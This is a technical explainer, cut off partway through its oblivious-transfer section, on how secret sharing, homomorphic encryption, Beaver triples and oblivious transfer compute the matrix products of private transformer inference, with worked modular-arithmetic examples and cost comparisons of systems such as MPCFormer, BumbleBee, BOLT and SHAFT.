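# Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplication in private transformer inference

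## The matrix products in a transformer and two ways to hide their inputs

Private inference runs a machine-learning model without revealing the input to the server or the weights to the client. The client is a person or organisation with private data, such as a medical note. The server belongs to a company that has trained a model and wants to keep its weights, the numbers that training produced, secret. The two parties run a cryptographic protocol, so the client does not have to trust the company with the note, as it would in an ordinary online service. The messages look random to the party that receives them, and at the end the client has the model's answer.

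Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer turns a text into a matrix with one row per token (a word or piece of a word) and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication. The rest consists of non-linear functions: softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one; GELU, a smooth function that acts on each entry separately; and layer normalisation, which gives each row a standard mean and spread.

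*Iron* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2022) began the study of private transformer inference between a client and a server. The traffic and computing time required have fallen considerably since then but remain high. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needed 6.4 GB of traffic to pass 128 tokens through BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights. With LLaMA-7B, a model about sixty times larger, it took roughly eight minutes per output token.

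In the early systems, the non-linear functions took most of the time. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts their share at more than 85 percent in the baseline that accompanied the MPCFormer system and at around 60 percent in Iron, though other researchers put Iron's figure above 75 percent. Better protocols for these functions have since left the linear layers with most of the running time in some designs. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (Yang, Liu and Yao, 2026) cites EncFormer, a recent system in which the linear layers account for more than 75 percent of execution time on graphics processors over a wide-area network. The choice of protocol for the matrix products therefore matters more now than it did in 2022.

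### What each party may learn

*A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines private inference by two conditions, correctness and security. A protocol is correct if it gives the same answer as the model. Security is defined using a hypothetical algorithm called a simulator. The protocol protects the server if an efficient simulator, given only the client's input and final answer, can produce a record indistinguishable from everything the client sees during a run, including the server's messages. The client could then have produced such a record without the server's help, so the messages teach it nothing about the weights beyond what the final answer reveals. Similarly, the protocol protects the client if a simulator can reproduce what the server sees, given the model but not the client's input.

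Some information stays public. In BumbleBee, the client learns the model's architecture and the result, and whether the server also learns the result depends on the application. In *BOLT*, a 2024 system by Pang, Zhu and colleagues, both parties also know the dimensions of every layer and the numerical precision used. A client that asks many questions may reconstruct parts of the model or its training data from the replies, and the definition does not cover such attacks. Pang and colleagues point to differential privacy, which adds random noise to outputs, as a separate remedy.

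Nearly all published systems assume semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn more from the messages they receive. Pang and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that one party is providing a service to the other, so they already trust each other to some extent, and that it allows much faster protocols. A party that stops sending messages can only prevent the inference from finishing, but the security proofs don't cover a client that sends malformed ciphertexts to extract the model's weights.

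### The products in one layer

BERT-base is the usual test model. It has 12 layers of identical shape, and with 128 tokens the input to each layer is a 128 × 768 matrix X. The layer first multiplies X by three weight matrices to obtain the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. It then splits each of these into 12 blocks of 64 columns, known as heads. Within each head, it multiplies the queries by the transposed keys, which gives a 128 × 128 table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the layer multiplies the attention weights by the values. It joins the 12 results side by side and multiplies them by another weight matrix, the output projection. The feed-forward part then multiplies by a weight matrix that widens the rows from 768 to 3,072 entries, applies GELU, and multiplies by a second weight matrix that narrows them back to 768.

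Multiplying an a × b matrix by a b × c matrix takes a × b × c multiplications of single numbers, which gives the following count for one layer.

| Product | Shape | Copies | Multiplications (millions) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input by query, key and value weights | 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 | 3 | 226.5 | weight |
| Queries by keys | 128 × 64 by 64 × 128 | 12 | 12.6 | attention |
| Attention weights by values | 128 × 128 by 128 × 64 | 12 | 12.6 | attention |
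| Output projection | 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 | 1 | 75.5 | weight |
| Feed-forward, widening | 128 × 768 by 768 × 3072 | 1 | 302.0 | weight |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | 128 × 3072 by 3072 × 768 | 1 | 302.0 | weight |

The total is about 931 million multiplications per layer, or 11.2 billion for the 12 layers. Much of the later protocol design depends on the distinction in the last column. The server knows one of the two matrices in a weight product, but in an attention product both matrices depend on the client's input, and neither party may see either one.

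For m tokens and width d, the weight products take 12md² multiplications and the attention products take 2m²d, so the attention products make up m/(6d + m) of the total. This share grows with the length of the text because the score table has one entry for every pair of tokens. With d = 768, it is 2.7 percent at 128 tokens, 10 percent at 512 and 50 percent at 4,608.

These counts don't reliably predict how much data a protocol sends. Pang and colleagues re-implemented Iron, which used secret shares to multiply two hidden matrices, and measured 4,918 MB of traffic per layer for multiplying attention weights by values. The widening feed-forward product, which multiplies a hidden matrix by the model's weights, took 95 MB despite needing 24 times as many multiplications.

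One more product comes before the layers, when the transformer looks up each token in an embedding table. The server must not see which row the client wants. Lu and colleagues treat the lookup as a weight product. The client's matrix has a single 1 in each row, in the column for that token, and the server's matrix is the whole table. For one token and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries, this takes 38.6 million multiplications, almost all by zero.

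### Fixed-point numbers and truncation

The protocols work on integers, so the parties first convert every real number to an integer. They choose a number of fractional bits f, multiply each number by 2^f, round the result and reduce it modulo 2^ℓ. The ring width ℓ is the number of bits in each value, and the upper half of the range represents negative numbers. Lu and colleagues use ℓ = 64 and f = 18. Pang and colleagues use 37 bits with 12 fractional bits for softmax and layer normalisation, and 21 bits with 11 fractional bits for GELU. They fine-tune the model beforehand so it tolerates the lower precision.

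Multiplying two numbers in this format doubles the number of fractional bits. With ℓ = 8 and f = 2, for example, all arithmetic is modulo 256 and the last two bits are fractional, so 1.5 is encoded as 6 and 2.25 as 9. Their product is 54, which has four fractional bits and therefore represents 54/16 = 3.375, the correct answer. To get back to two fractional bits, the parties divide by 4 and round down, which gives 13, or 3.25. This step is called truncation or rescaling. The error of 0.125 is large only because the example has so few fractional bits. With 18 fractional bits, one truncation introduces an error of less than four millionths.

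Without truncation, fractional bits would accumulate with each multiplication. Two factors with 18 fractional bits give a product with 36, and a third factor brings it to 54, which leaves 10 of the 64 bits for the sign and the whole-number part. The next multiplication would overflow. A matrix product needs only one truncation for each entry of the result, since the parties can add up all the terms of a row-by-column product first. The output projection therefore needs 98,304 truncations for 75.5 million multiplications. Some products need no truncation. BOLT, for example, varies the precision from layer to layer, and its widening feed-forward product has 11 fractional bits, the same number the GELU protocol takes as input.

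### Additive shares and cross terms

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random parts, one per party, that add up to it modulo 2^ℓ. For example, two parties could share 6 modulo 256 by holding 200 and 62, which add up to 262 = 256 + 6. Each part alone is uniformly random and carries no information about the 6. To share a matrix, the parties share each entry this way.

Addition of shared values costs nothing in communication. Each party adds its own parts, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication by a publicly known constant works the same way. Multiplying two shared matrices is harder, as the expansion shows. Let the client hold X₀ and Y₀ and the server X₁ and Y₁. Then

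(X₀ + X₁)(Y₀ + Y₁) = X₀Y₀ + X₁Y₁ + X₀Y₁ + X₁Y₀ (mod 2^ℓ).

The client can compute X₀Y₀ alone, and the server can compute X₁Y₁ alone. The last two terms are cross terms, which neither party can compute alone because each combines the client's share of one matrix with the server's share of the other.

To continue the example, let 6 have the shares 200 (client) and 62 (server), and let 9 have the shares 77 (client) and 188 (server). Modulo 256, the client's own product is 200 × 77 = 40 and the server's is 62 × 188 = 136. The cross terms are 200 × 188 = 224 and 62 × 77 = 166. The four products add up to 566, and 566 − 512 = 54, as before. A protocol that computes a cross term must output it as a fresh pair of random shares, because a party that saw the value 224 could learn something about the other party's share.

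A weight product has one cross term, and an attention product has two. In the weight product XW = X₀W + X₁W, the server knows W in full and can compute X₁W by itself, so the only cross term is X₀W. The cross terms in an attention product are Q₀K₁ᵀ and Q₁K₀ᵀ. Lu and colleagues therefore run a protocol for multiplying private matrices once for a weight product and twice for an attention product. Each cross term multiplies matrices of the same shapes as the original product, so attention products account for 5.3 percent of the multiplications in cross terms, compared with 2.7 percent of those in the original products.

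An attention product can be organised with or without secret sharing, and *SecDTD* (2026) contrasts BumbleBee with BOLT on this point. In BumbleBee, each party uses its own share as an unencrypted matrix, so the encrypted operation is always a ciphertext times known numbers. In BOLT, the server holds both the queries and the keys in encrypted form and multiplies the two ciphertexts. This avoids the cross terms, but the encrypted operation takes more computation.

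Shares also complicate truncation. Suppose the product 54 has the shares 160 (client) and 150 (server). If each party divides its own share by 4 and rounds down, they hold 40 and 37, which add up to 77 instead of 13. The original shares add up to 310, which wraps around the modulus of 256 once, so dividing them by 4 leaves an excess of 256/4, or 64. The parties must subtract this excess, but neither can tell from its own share whether a wrap occurred. They can run a comparison protocol that gives them the answer in shared form, or they can simply assume a wrap. For a positive value x, random shares fail to wrap with a probability of about x/2^ℓ, which is about one in five here but negligible for small values in a 64-bit ring.

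### Arithmetic on encrypted polynomials

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets someone without the key add and multiply encrypted values. The client can encrypt its share X₀ and send it to the server, which can then compute an encryption of X₀W without learning anything about X₀. The schemes in use are lattice-based, and their security depends on the difficulty of a problem called ring learning with errors. Roughly, adding a small random error to the product of a polynomial and a secret polynomial makes the result look random.

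The plaintext in such a scheme is a polynomial with N coefficients, each an integer modulo t. The server multiplies polynomials under the rule that X^N equals −1, so the product also has N coefficients. The client must decide how to arrange the entries of a matrix in the polynomial, a problem called packing. It can place them directly in the coefficients, or use an encoding with N separate slots on which every operation acts slot by slot.

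A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, c₀ and c₁, whose coefficients are integers modulo a much larger number q, the ciphertext modulus. The secret key is a polynomial s with small coefficients. In the BFV scheme, which BOLT uses, the two parts satisfy

c₀ + c₁s = (q/t)·m + e (mod q),

where m is the message and e is the noise, the small random error that makes the scheme secure. To decrypt, the client computes the left side, multiplies by t/q and rounds to the nearest integer. Rounding removes the noise as long as every coefficient of e stays below q/(2t). CKKS, the scheme behind several later systems, works differently: it lets the noise merge with the low-order digits of the message and returns an approximate result.

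A ciphertext consists of two polynomials with N coefficients of log₂ q bits each, so its size is 2 × N × log₂ q bits. For matrix products, Lu and colleagues use N = 8,192 and q ≈ 2^147, which gives 2 × 8,192 × 147 = 2,408,448 bits, or 301,056 bytes. Such a ciphertext carries 8,192 values of 64 bits, or 65,536 bytes, so encryption expands the data about 4.6 times. The 128 × 768 input of a BERT-base layer has 98,304 entries, which fill 12 ciphertexts if the packing leaves no gaps. That makes 3.6 MB of ciphertext, against 0.8 MB for the same matrix as a 64-bit share. Although shares are smaller than ciphertexts, protocols that use only sharing have heavy traffic because of the cross terms.

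Every operation on a ciphertext increases its noise. Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise, which hardly matters, but multiplying by a plaintext polynomial can increase the noise by a factor of up to N times the largest coefficient. With 64-bit coefficients and N = 8,192 = 2^13, that factor can approach 2^77. Lu and colleagues' parameters put the limit for correct decryption at q/(2t) = 2^82, which leaves room for only one such multiplication. The size of q therefore depends on the multiplicative depth, the number of successive multiplications a ciphertext must undergo. BOLT, for example, uses a modulus of about 180 bits for weight products that stand alone and about 218 bits for the parts of the layer that contain attention products, where the server multiplies ciphertexts by each other. The usual security tables allow roughly 218 bits at most for N = 8,192, so a deeper computation would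 need polynomials twice as long.

Schemes that fix the depth in advance are called levelled. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) adds bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext so that computation can continue. Pang and colleagues judged bootstrapping too computationally demanding in 2024. A protocol that returns to secret shares after each product does not need it, because the client decrypts its share and then encrypts a new share with fresh, small noise for the next product.

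The operations differ greatly in cost. Addition is the cheapest, because the server only adds matching coefficients. To multiply a ciphertext by a plaintext, it multiplies both c₀ and c₁ by the same known polynomial, which means two polynomial products. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes four polynomial products and leaves an awkward result:

(c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s².

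The term in s² makes the ciphertext three polynomials long. The server reduces it to two with a key switch, which breaks one polynomial into several pieces with small coefficients and multiplies each piece by auxiliary key material that the client supplied beforehand. A rotation, which moves entries between slots, also needs a key switch. The rearrangement only permutes coefficients, but it leaves the ciphertext under a permuted key, so the server has to convert it back to the original key. Rotation therefore takes much more computation than multiplication by a plaintext, and multiplication of two ciphertexts takes the most. Yang and colleagues describe key switching as a major bottleneck in encrypted matrix multiplication, and much of the work on packing since 2022 has aimed to avoid it.

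### From a ciphertext back to shares

Softmax and GELU are awkward to compute under encryption, so most two-party systems convert the result of each product back to shares. Suppose the server has an encryption of U = X₀W. It draws a random matrix R, subtracts it under encryption and sends the result to the client. The client decrypts U − R and the server keeps R, which gives them additive shares of U. If U is 54 and R is 150, the client decrypts 54 − 150 = −96, which is 160 modulo 256, and the two parties hold the same shares as in the truncation example. Since R is uniformly random, the client learns nothing about U from its share. In a weight product, the server then adds its own term X₁W to R, so that the parties hold shares of the whole product.

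The random matrix hides the message but not the noise. After the multiplication, the noise in the ciphertext is roughly the client's original noise times the polynomial that encodes the server's weights. The client holds the secret key and chose the original noise, so it can subtract the decrypted message from the raw value of c₀ + c₁s and try to solve for the weights from what remains. The server prevents this by noise flooding, which means adding fresh random noise far larger than the existing noise before it sends the ciphertext. If the old noise is at most B and the new noise is spread evenly up to B′, the client's chance of telling two sets of weights apart is on the order of B/B′ for each coefficient. Each extra bit of flooding halves that chance but uses up one bit of the room for noise below q/(2t), so flooding requires a larger q.

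BumbleBee needs two versions of this step. For entry-by-entry products, which use slots, the server floods the ciphertext with noise of up to 98 bits, against a decryption limit of about 102. For matrix products, which use coefficients, the server hides both the message and the noise by adding a polynomial that is uniformly random over the whole range of q, together with a fresh encryption of zero. The parties then derive their shares by scaling down and rounding, which can leave the result wrong by 1 in the last place. This error is harmless in a coefficient because truncation removes the low bits anyway, but in slots it would spread during decoding and ruin the values, so the second method can't be used for entry-by-entry products.

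Slot encoding requires a suitable prime t, but the protocols for non-linear functions need shares modulo 2^ℓ. BOLT therefore converts its shares from one modulus to the other after each encrypted product, which takes a comparison and a selection for every entry. In the opposite direction, it skips the conversion and accepts an error with probability |x|/2^ℓ, by the same reasoning as for truncation. The remaining conversions take between 2 and 9 percent of BOLT's running time. BumbleBee avoids these conversions by working modulo 2^ℓ throughout its matrix products.

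### Oblivious transfer and the usual trade-off

The parties can also compute a cross term without homomorphic encryption. One way is to use up Beaver triples, which are random products that a trusted dealer secret-shared between the parties in advance. Another is oblivious transfer (OT), in which a receiver gets one of a sender's messages and the sender does not learn which. In the basic form, the sender inputs two messages, m₀ and m₁, and the receiver inputs a bit c. The receiver gets m_c and learns nothing about the other message, and the sender gets no output.

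A variant called correlated OT lets two parties multiply a number by a bit and hold the product as additive shares. The sender inputs a number Δ and the receiver inputs a bit c. The protocol gives the sender a random number r and the receiver r + cΔ. If the sender takes −r as its share, the two shares add up to cΔ. Multiplying by a longer number takes one such step for each of its bits, which accounts for the volume of messages.

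The literature usually describes the choice as a trade-off between the heavier computation of homomorphic encryption and the heavier communication of secret sharing. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues does so, and lists Beaver triples and OT among the methods that need more communication. Pang and colleagues agree, and add that neither technique is better in general. They chose homomorphic encryption for all the matrix products in BOLT, reasoning that faster hardware can speed up computation, while communication is harder to reduce.

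The claim is plausible, but the measurements behind it do not always separate traffic from computation. Lu and colleagues timed one product of shape 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 on a network of 1 gigabit per second. An OT-based protocol sent 18.41 GB and took 160 seconds. An encrypted product with coefficient packing, before any of their own improvements, sent 30 MB and took 0.66 seconds. That is about 600 times less data, which confirms the part of the claim about traffic. The timings are almost no evidence about computation, because 18.41 GB takes about 158 seconds to cross such a link even if the processors do nothing. A fair test has to vary the network and measure weight products and attention products separately, because the second cross term, or the multiplication of two ciphertexts that replaces it, can change which method is more efficient. The results also need to specify whether they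 include the offline phase, which runs before the input is known, since a dealer can move most of the work of sharing there.

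## Multiplying shares with a trusted dealer, as in MPCFormer

Beaver triples let the parties compute cross terms with little work, because a trusted dealer does the hard part of the multiplication before the input arrives. Donald Beaver proposed the method in 1991. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) built it into a software library with the same programming interface as PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks. *MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) used that library to run BERT models privately.

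### Beaver triples for matrices

Suppose the client and the server hold additive shares of an m × n matrix X and an n × k matrix Y, and want shares of XY. In the offline phase, the dealer draws two uniformly random matrices, A with the shape of X and B with the shape of Y. It computes C = AB and splits all three into shares. The client receives A₀, B₀ and C₀, and the server receives A₁, B₁ and C₁. *Secure Federated Transfer Learning* (2018) sets out this matrix form of the Beaver triple.

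The online phase has three steps:

1. The client sends X₀ − A₀ and Y₀ − B₀ to the server, which sends X₁ − A₁ and Y₁ − B₁ in return.
2. Both parties add up what they sent and received. They now know E = X − A and F = Y − B, which cryptographers call opening the two differences.
3. The client computes Z₀ = C₀ + A₀F + EY₀, and the server computes Z₁ = C₁ + A₁F + EY₁.

These results are shares of the product, because

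Z₀ + Z₁ = C + AF + EY = AB + A(Y − B) + (X − A)Y = XY (mod 2^ℓ).

The proof needs only the distributive law, which holds for matrices as well as numbers. Knott and colleagues use the same procedure for convolutions, the main operation in image-recognition networks.

Using the numbers from the previous section, the parties multiply 6 by 9 modulo 256. The client holds the shares 200 and 77, and the server holds 62 and 188. The dealer chooses a = 100 and b = 30, so c = ab = 3,000 = 184. It gives the client 37, 210 and 5 as shares of a, b and c, and gives the server 63, 76 and 179. The client sends 200 − 37 = 163 and 77 − 210 = 123, and the server sends 62 − 63 = 255 and 188 − 76 = 112. Both parties compute e = 163 + 255 = 162 and f = 123 + 112 = 235. The client's result is 5 + 37 × 235 + 162 × 77 = 182, and the server's is 179 + 63 × 235 + 162 × 188 = 128. These add up to 310, which is 54 modulo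 256.

The opened values reveal nothing about X and Y, because neither party knows A or B and every possible opened value is equally likely. This holds only if the parties never reuse A for another input, because subtracting one opened matrix from the other would then give the difference between the two inputs.

### Traffic and computation for one product

Each party sends one number for every entry of X and Y, or (mn + nk)ℓ bits. Both parties send their messages in the same round. To multiply a 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 matrix with 64-bit shares, each party sends 688,128 numbers, or 5.5 MB, for a total of 11 MB. This is a little over a third of the 30 MB that Lu and colleagues measured for an encrypted product of this shape, though their protocol doesn't need a dealer.

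Using a triple for whole matrices reduces communication because the parties mask each entry only once, however many multiplications it is used in. If they used a separate triple for each of the 75.5 million multiplications, each party would send 1.2 GB, or 219 times as much.

Most of the 5.5 MB is masked weights. The weights do not change between inferences, so the parties could open W − B once and keep it. The dealer would then supply a fresh A and C = AB for the same B each time, and each party would send only 0.8 MB per product. CrypTen does not appear to do this, since Knott and colleagues observe that larger batches reduce the traffic per sample, partly because the weight matrices do not grow with the batch.

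CrypTen also splits the weights into shares, as if neither party knew them, which doubles the traffic of a weight product. If the server used its weights directly, the parties would need a triple only for the cross term X₀W. The client would send only the masked X₀ and the server only the masked W, instead of each sending masked shares of both X and W.

Attention products need no special treatment in this design and require little communication. With 128 tokens, each party sends 2.4 MB to multiply attention weights by values in all 12 heads, less than half the traffic of the output projection. Both parties together send 4.7 MB, compared with 4,918 MB for the same step in Iron. Much of that gap is due to the dealer, and the 4.7 MB excludes the data the dealer must send.

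The local products run on ordinary graphics processors, but the usual matrix libraries for these processors multiply floating-point numbers and do not support 64-bit integers. CrypTen therefore splits each 64-bit integer into four 16-bit pieces and multiplies the pieces as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which represent such small products exactly. Of the 16 pairs of pieces, six contribute only multiples of 2^64, which are zero in the ring, so only ten matrix products are needed. Where the values allow it, CrypTen uses three 22-bit pieces and six products.

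### MPCFormer's measurements

Li and colleagues ran BERT-base on 512 tokens across two Amazon cloud machines, each with one V100 GPU, connected by 10-gigabit Ethernet. One inference took 59.0 seconds, compared with less than one second without protection. They broke the traffic down as follows.

| Function | Traffic (GB) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| GELU | 14.8 | 9.6 |
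| Softmax | 50.3 | 34.1 |

The times in the last column seem to cover communication only. They add up to 46.2 seconds, close to the 46.4 seconds that Li and colleagues report for communication in the whole run, and they are nearly proportional to the traffic. The remaining 12.6 seconds went to computation, including the local matrix products. The matrix products therefore took more than 2.5 of the 59.0 seconds, but they cannot have taken much more than 11 seconds, because the fastest version of MPCFormer performs the same products and took only about 11 seconds in total.

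The formula for matrix triples provides an independent check on the 3.5 GB figure. The table below gives calculated values, which assume 64-bit shares and count the data both parties send across all 12 layers.

| Product | Traffic at 512 tokens (GB) | Of which masked weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Input by query, key and value weights | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Queries by keys | 0.15 | 0 |
| Attention weights by values | 0.68 | 0 |
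| Output projection | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Feed-forward, widening | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Embedding lookup | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Total | 3.49 | 1.73 |

The layers account for 2.87 GB, and the remaining 0.63 GB depends on how the system looks up tokens in the embedding table. In CrypTen's text-classification test, Knott and colleagues multiplied a vector of word counts by the whole table. If MPCFormer did the equivalent with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 entries, the total comes to 3.49 GB, which matches the reported figure.

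Half of this traffic is masked weights, so opening them once and keeping the result would have left about 1.8 GB per inference. That saving would have been small in a run that sent more than 68 GB.

### Why MPCFormer replaced softmax and GELU

In the table of measurements, the matrix products caused 5 percent of the traffic and softmax caused 73 percent. With 512 tokens, softmax acted on 37.7 million scores, so it used about 1,300 bytes per score. One Beaver multiplication of two numbers takes 32 bytes, counting both directions, so each softmax entry used as much traffic as about 40 multiplications. CrypTen computes the exponential by repeated squaring and first subtracts the largest score in the row to prevent overflow. Finding that score requires comparisons, each of which takes seven rounds, compared with one for a multiplication.

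Li and colleagues therefore left the matrix products alone and changed the model. They replaced GELU with the quadratic 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, which needs one multiplication of hidden values. They replaced softmax with

(xᵢ + c)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ + c)²,

where c is a constant. This still gives non-negative weights that add up to one, but it needs neither exponentials nor a maximum.

The replacements are poor approximations. At x = 0, for example, GELU is 0 and its quadratic replacement is 0.5. The model has to learn to work with the new functions, so Li and colleagues used distillation, training a copy with the new functions (the student) to imitate the original model (the teacher). Training reduced the squared difference between the two models' embeddings, attention weights, layer outputs and final predictions.

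On IMDb, a set of film reviews, the modified model ran 5.3 times as fast with 512 tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 93.9 percent. Replacing GELU alone made it 1.24 times as fast, and replacing softmax alone made it 2.65 times as fast. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the model ran 2.2 times as fast with 128 tokens, and its average score fell from 82.8 to 80.3, or 97 percent of the original. The speedup was smaller because softmax takes up less of the running time when the text is short. Without distillation, the same architecture trained on the tasks in the ordinary way averaged only 60.9.

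Scores on some of the small GLUE datasets fell by more than the average. On STS-B, with 5,700 training examples, the score fell from 89.1 to 80.3. On CoLA, with 8,500, it fell from 57.8 to 52.6, and on RTE, also small, from 69.7 to 64.9. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, the modified model scored 84.9 against 84.7 for the original. Dataset size does not fully explain the losses, since the score on MRPC, with only 3,500 examples, fell by just 1.6 points. Kei and Chow (2025), in *SHAFT*, object to these losses and to the retraining, which needs unencrypted training data for each task and is not always feasible.

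The change also made the matrix products a larger share of the total time. A speedup of 5.26 reduces the total from 59.0 seconds to about 11.2, but the matrix products still need 2.5 seconds of communication. That communication alone takes more than a fifth of the new total.

### The cost of triples and the risk of collusion

Li and colleagues do not say where the triples behind the 59.0 seconds came from. They mention that CrypTen may involve a trusted third party, and elsewhere that oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption could produce the triples, but they do not report the time or communication needed to make or deliver them. CrypTen relies on a dealer, which Knott and colleagues chose for efficiency. They planned to add alternatives.

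Delivering the triples can require more communication than the online phase. The dealer gives each party a share of A, B and C, which is mn + nk + mk numbers. For the 12 layers and the embedding lookup at 512 tokens, this is about 2.4 GB per party, whereas each party sends about 1.7 GB online. A dealer can avoid most of this by sending short random seeds. The client expands its seed into all three of its shares, and the server expands another into A₁ and B₁, so the dealer only has to send C₁ in full, which is about 0.7 GB. Softmax and GELU need additional triples. Without seeds, a triple for multiplying two single numbers requires the dealer to send three numbers to each party, while each party sends two online, so delivery would exceed the online traffic by half.

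An honest dealer that takes no part in the online phase learns nothing about the input or the weights. If the dealer colludes with the server, the client loses all protection, because the server has seen E = X − A and the dealer knows A, so they can add the two to get X. In the example above, the server saw 162 and the dealer chose 100, and 162 + 100 = 262, which is 6 modulo 256. The same addition works for every product in the model, including the embedding lookup, so the server would recover the client's text. A dealer that colluded with the client could recover every weight matrix by adding B to F = W − B. Knott and colleagues prove that their protocol stays secure even if all but one of the computing parties collude, but the dealer is not one of those parties. A dealer that could read the messages between the parties could recover the input and the weights without colluding with anyone,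 so the parties have to encrypt their connection.

### The dispute over local truncation

Each product also needs a truncation. In CrypTen's two-party version, each party divides its own share and sends nothing. Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, who describe a later dealer-based system in *Sigma*, call this insecure, citing earlier research on the "cheap local truncations" used by CrypTen and many other systems. They use an exact protocol instead, which takes more work.

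The small example suggests how local truncation can fail to meet the formal definition. Dividing 54 by 4 with the shares 160 and 150 gives 40 + 37 − 64 = 13, the correct result. With the shares 163 and 147, which also represent 54, the parties get 40 + 36 − 64 = 12. Whether the result is 12 or 13 depends on the last two bits of the client's share, which the client knows, and on the last two bits of the hidden number, which truncation should have discarded. A client that later saw the result could therefore infer something about those discarded bits. A simulator would have to reproduce the client's messages and the result together, which it cannot do without the discarded bits.

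Kei and Chow disagree. They note that CrypTen has two truncation protocols and that the published attack applies to the interactive one for three or more parties, which misuses its precomputed randomness. They use the two-party version, which they say "remains secure". The disagreement is partly about what an ideal truncation should output. If it must round down exactly, or round at random independently of the shares, local truncation does not meet the definition. The rounding effect involves only low-order bits, so it leaks much less than collusion with the dealer would.

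Local truncation also gives a wrong result in the rare cases where the shares do not wrap. CrypTen uses 64-bit shares with 16 fractional bits by default. Before truncation, a product with the value 1 is stored as 2^32, so the failure probability is 2^32/2^64, or about one in 4.3 billion. BERT-base with 512 tokens has about 85 million matrix-product entries to truncate. If their average absolute value is 1, about one inference in 50 will contain a failure, and failures are more frequent with larger values. Each affected entry is wrong by about 4.3 billion. Exact truncation prevents these failures as well as the leak.

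### SHAFT

SHAFT, which Kei and Chow presented in February 2025, keeps CrypTen's matrix triples and speeds up the non-linear functions without retraining the model. It clips softmax inputs to between −4 and 12 and approximates softmax in 16 steps, so the number of rounds does not depend on the length of the text. It approximates GELU with a sum of eight sine waves. With BERT-base, accuracy on the QNLI task was 90.38 percent, compared with 90.77 for the unprotected model. On CoLA, the score fell from 57.8 to 56.9, while MPCFormer lost five points.

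The setting differs from MPCFormer's. The client and the model's owner split their data between two servers that must not collude, and a third company supplies the triples. This company can also help with the embedding lookup by preparing shares of a random position r and of a vector that has a single 1 at position r. The servers open the difference between the real position and r, and each rotates its share of the vector by that amount. After this one round of communication, they hold shares of a vector with the 1 at the real position, which they multiply by the embedding table.

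With SHAFT's more efficient non-linear functions, matrix products took 58 to 77 percent of computation time. Kei and Chow attribute this to splitting 64-bit numbers into pieces, and estimate that a better method for graphics processors could cut computation time by more than half. Softmax and GELU still caused most of the traffic.

The speed comparisons in Kei and Chow's original paper are unreliable. It reported 28.6 seconds and 10.46 GB of traffic for BERT-base with 128 tokens, against 153 seconds for BumbleBee on a local network. Kei and Chow calculated their time from the measured computation, the traffic and an assumed network speed, and counted the traffic twice, once for each party. The resulting 20.9 GB would take 20.9 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, which fits their total, but 167 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, the speed Lu and colleagues used for BumbleBee.

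In December 2025 Kei and Chow published a revision with corrected numbers. They now report that SHAFT runs at 2.6 to 3.7 times BumbleBee's speed on a local network, down from 4.6 to 5.3 times, and the abstract no longer gives a wide-area comparison. SHAFT's claimed saving in traffic relative to SIGMA rose from 25–41 percent to 62–70 percent, which implies roughly half the traffic first reported, or about 5 GB for BERT-base. The original paper did not separate the offline and online phases because CrypTen makes this difficult, but Kei and Chow state that the offline phase requires far more resources.

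## Multiplying shares without a dealer, by oblivious transfer

Two parties that do not want to rely on a dealer can compute the cross terms themselves with oblivious transfer. This requires far more traffic than Beaver triples, because the amount of data grows with the number of multiplications instead of the size of the matrices. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method as part of a system for private image recognition. Later researchers have used the system's library, SCI, as a baseline for matrix products.

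### One cross term, bit by bit

In correlated oblivious transfer (OT), the receiver gets the sender's random offset r if the receiver's bit is 0 and r + Δ if the bit is 1. For the cross term X₀W of a weight product, the server is the sender and the client is the receiver.

Suppose again that the parties multiply 6 by 9 modulo 256, but now the 9 is a weight that the server knows. The client holds 200 and the server holds 62 as shares of the 6. The server computes 62 × 9 = 46 alone, which leaves the cross term 200 × 9 = 8. Since 200 = 8 + 64 + 128, the cross term is the sum of 9 × 8, 9 × 64 and 9 × 128. The server must not learn which powers of two are in the sum, so it offers the products of 9 with all eight powers, one per transfer, and the client uses the bits of its share to select among them.

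| Power of two | Client's bit | Server's number Δ | Server's offset r | Client receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 0 | 18 | 203 | 203 |
| 4 | 0 | 36 | 90 | 90 |
| 8 | 1 | 72 | 41 | 113 |
| 16 | 0 | 144 | 150 | 150 |
| 32 | 0 | 32 | 66 | 66 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 229 | 37 |
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 108 | 236 |

The client adds up the values it received and gets 912, which is 144 modulo 256. The server's offsets add up to 904, or 136 modulo 256, and it takes −136, or 120, as its share. The two shares sum to 264, which is 8 modulo 256. The server then adds its own 46 to its share and holds 166. The shares now sum to 310, which is 54 modulo 256.

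For matrices, each entry of X₀ multiplies a whole row of W, so each bit of that entry determines whether the row, scaled by a power of two, is added to a row of the result. The server offers the scaled row with a separate random offset for each of the row's entries. For an attention product, the parties run the procedure twice.

### The traffic formula

Let X₀ be m × n and W be n × k. The client has mn entries of ℓ bits each, so the parties need mnℓ transfers.

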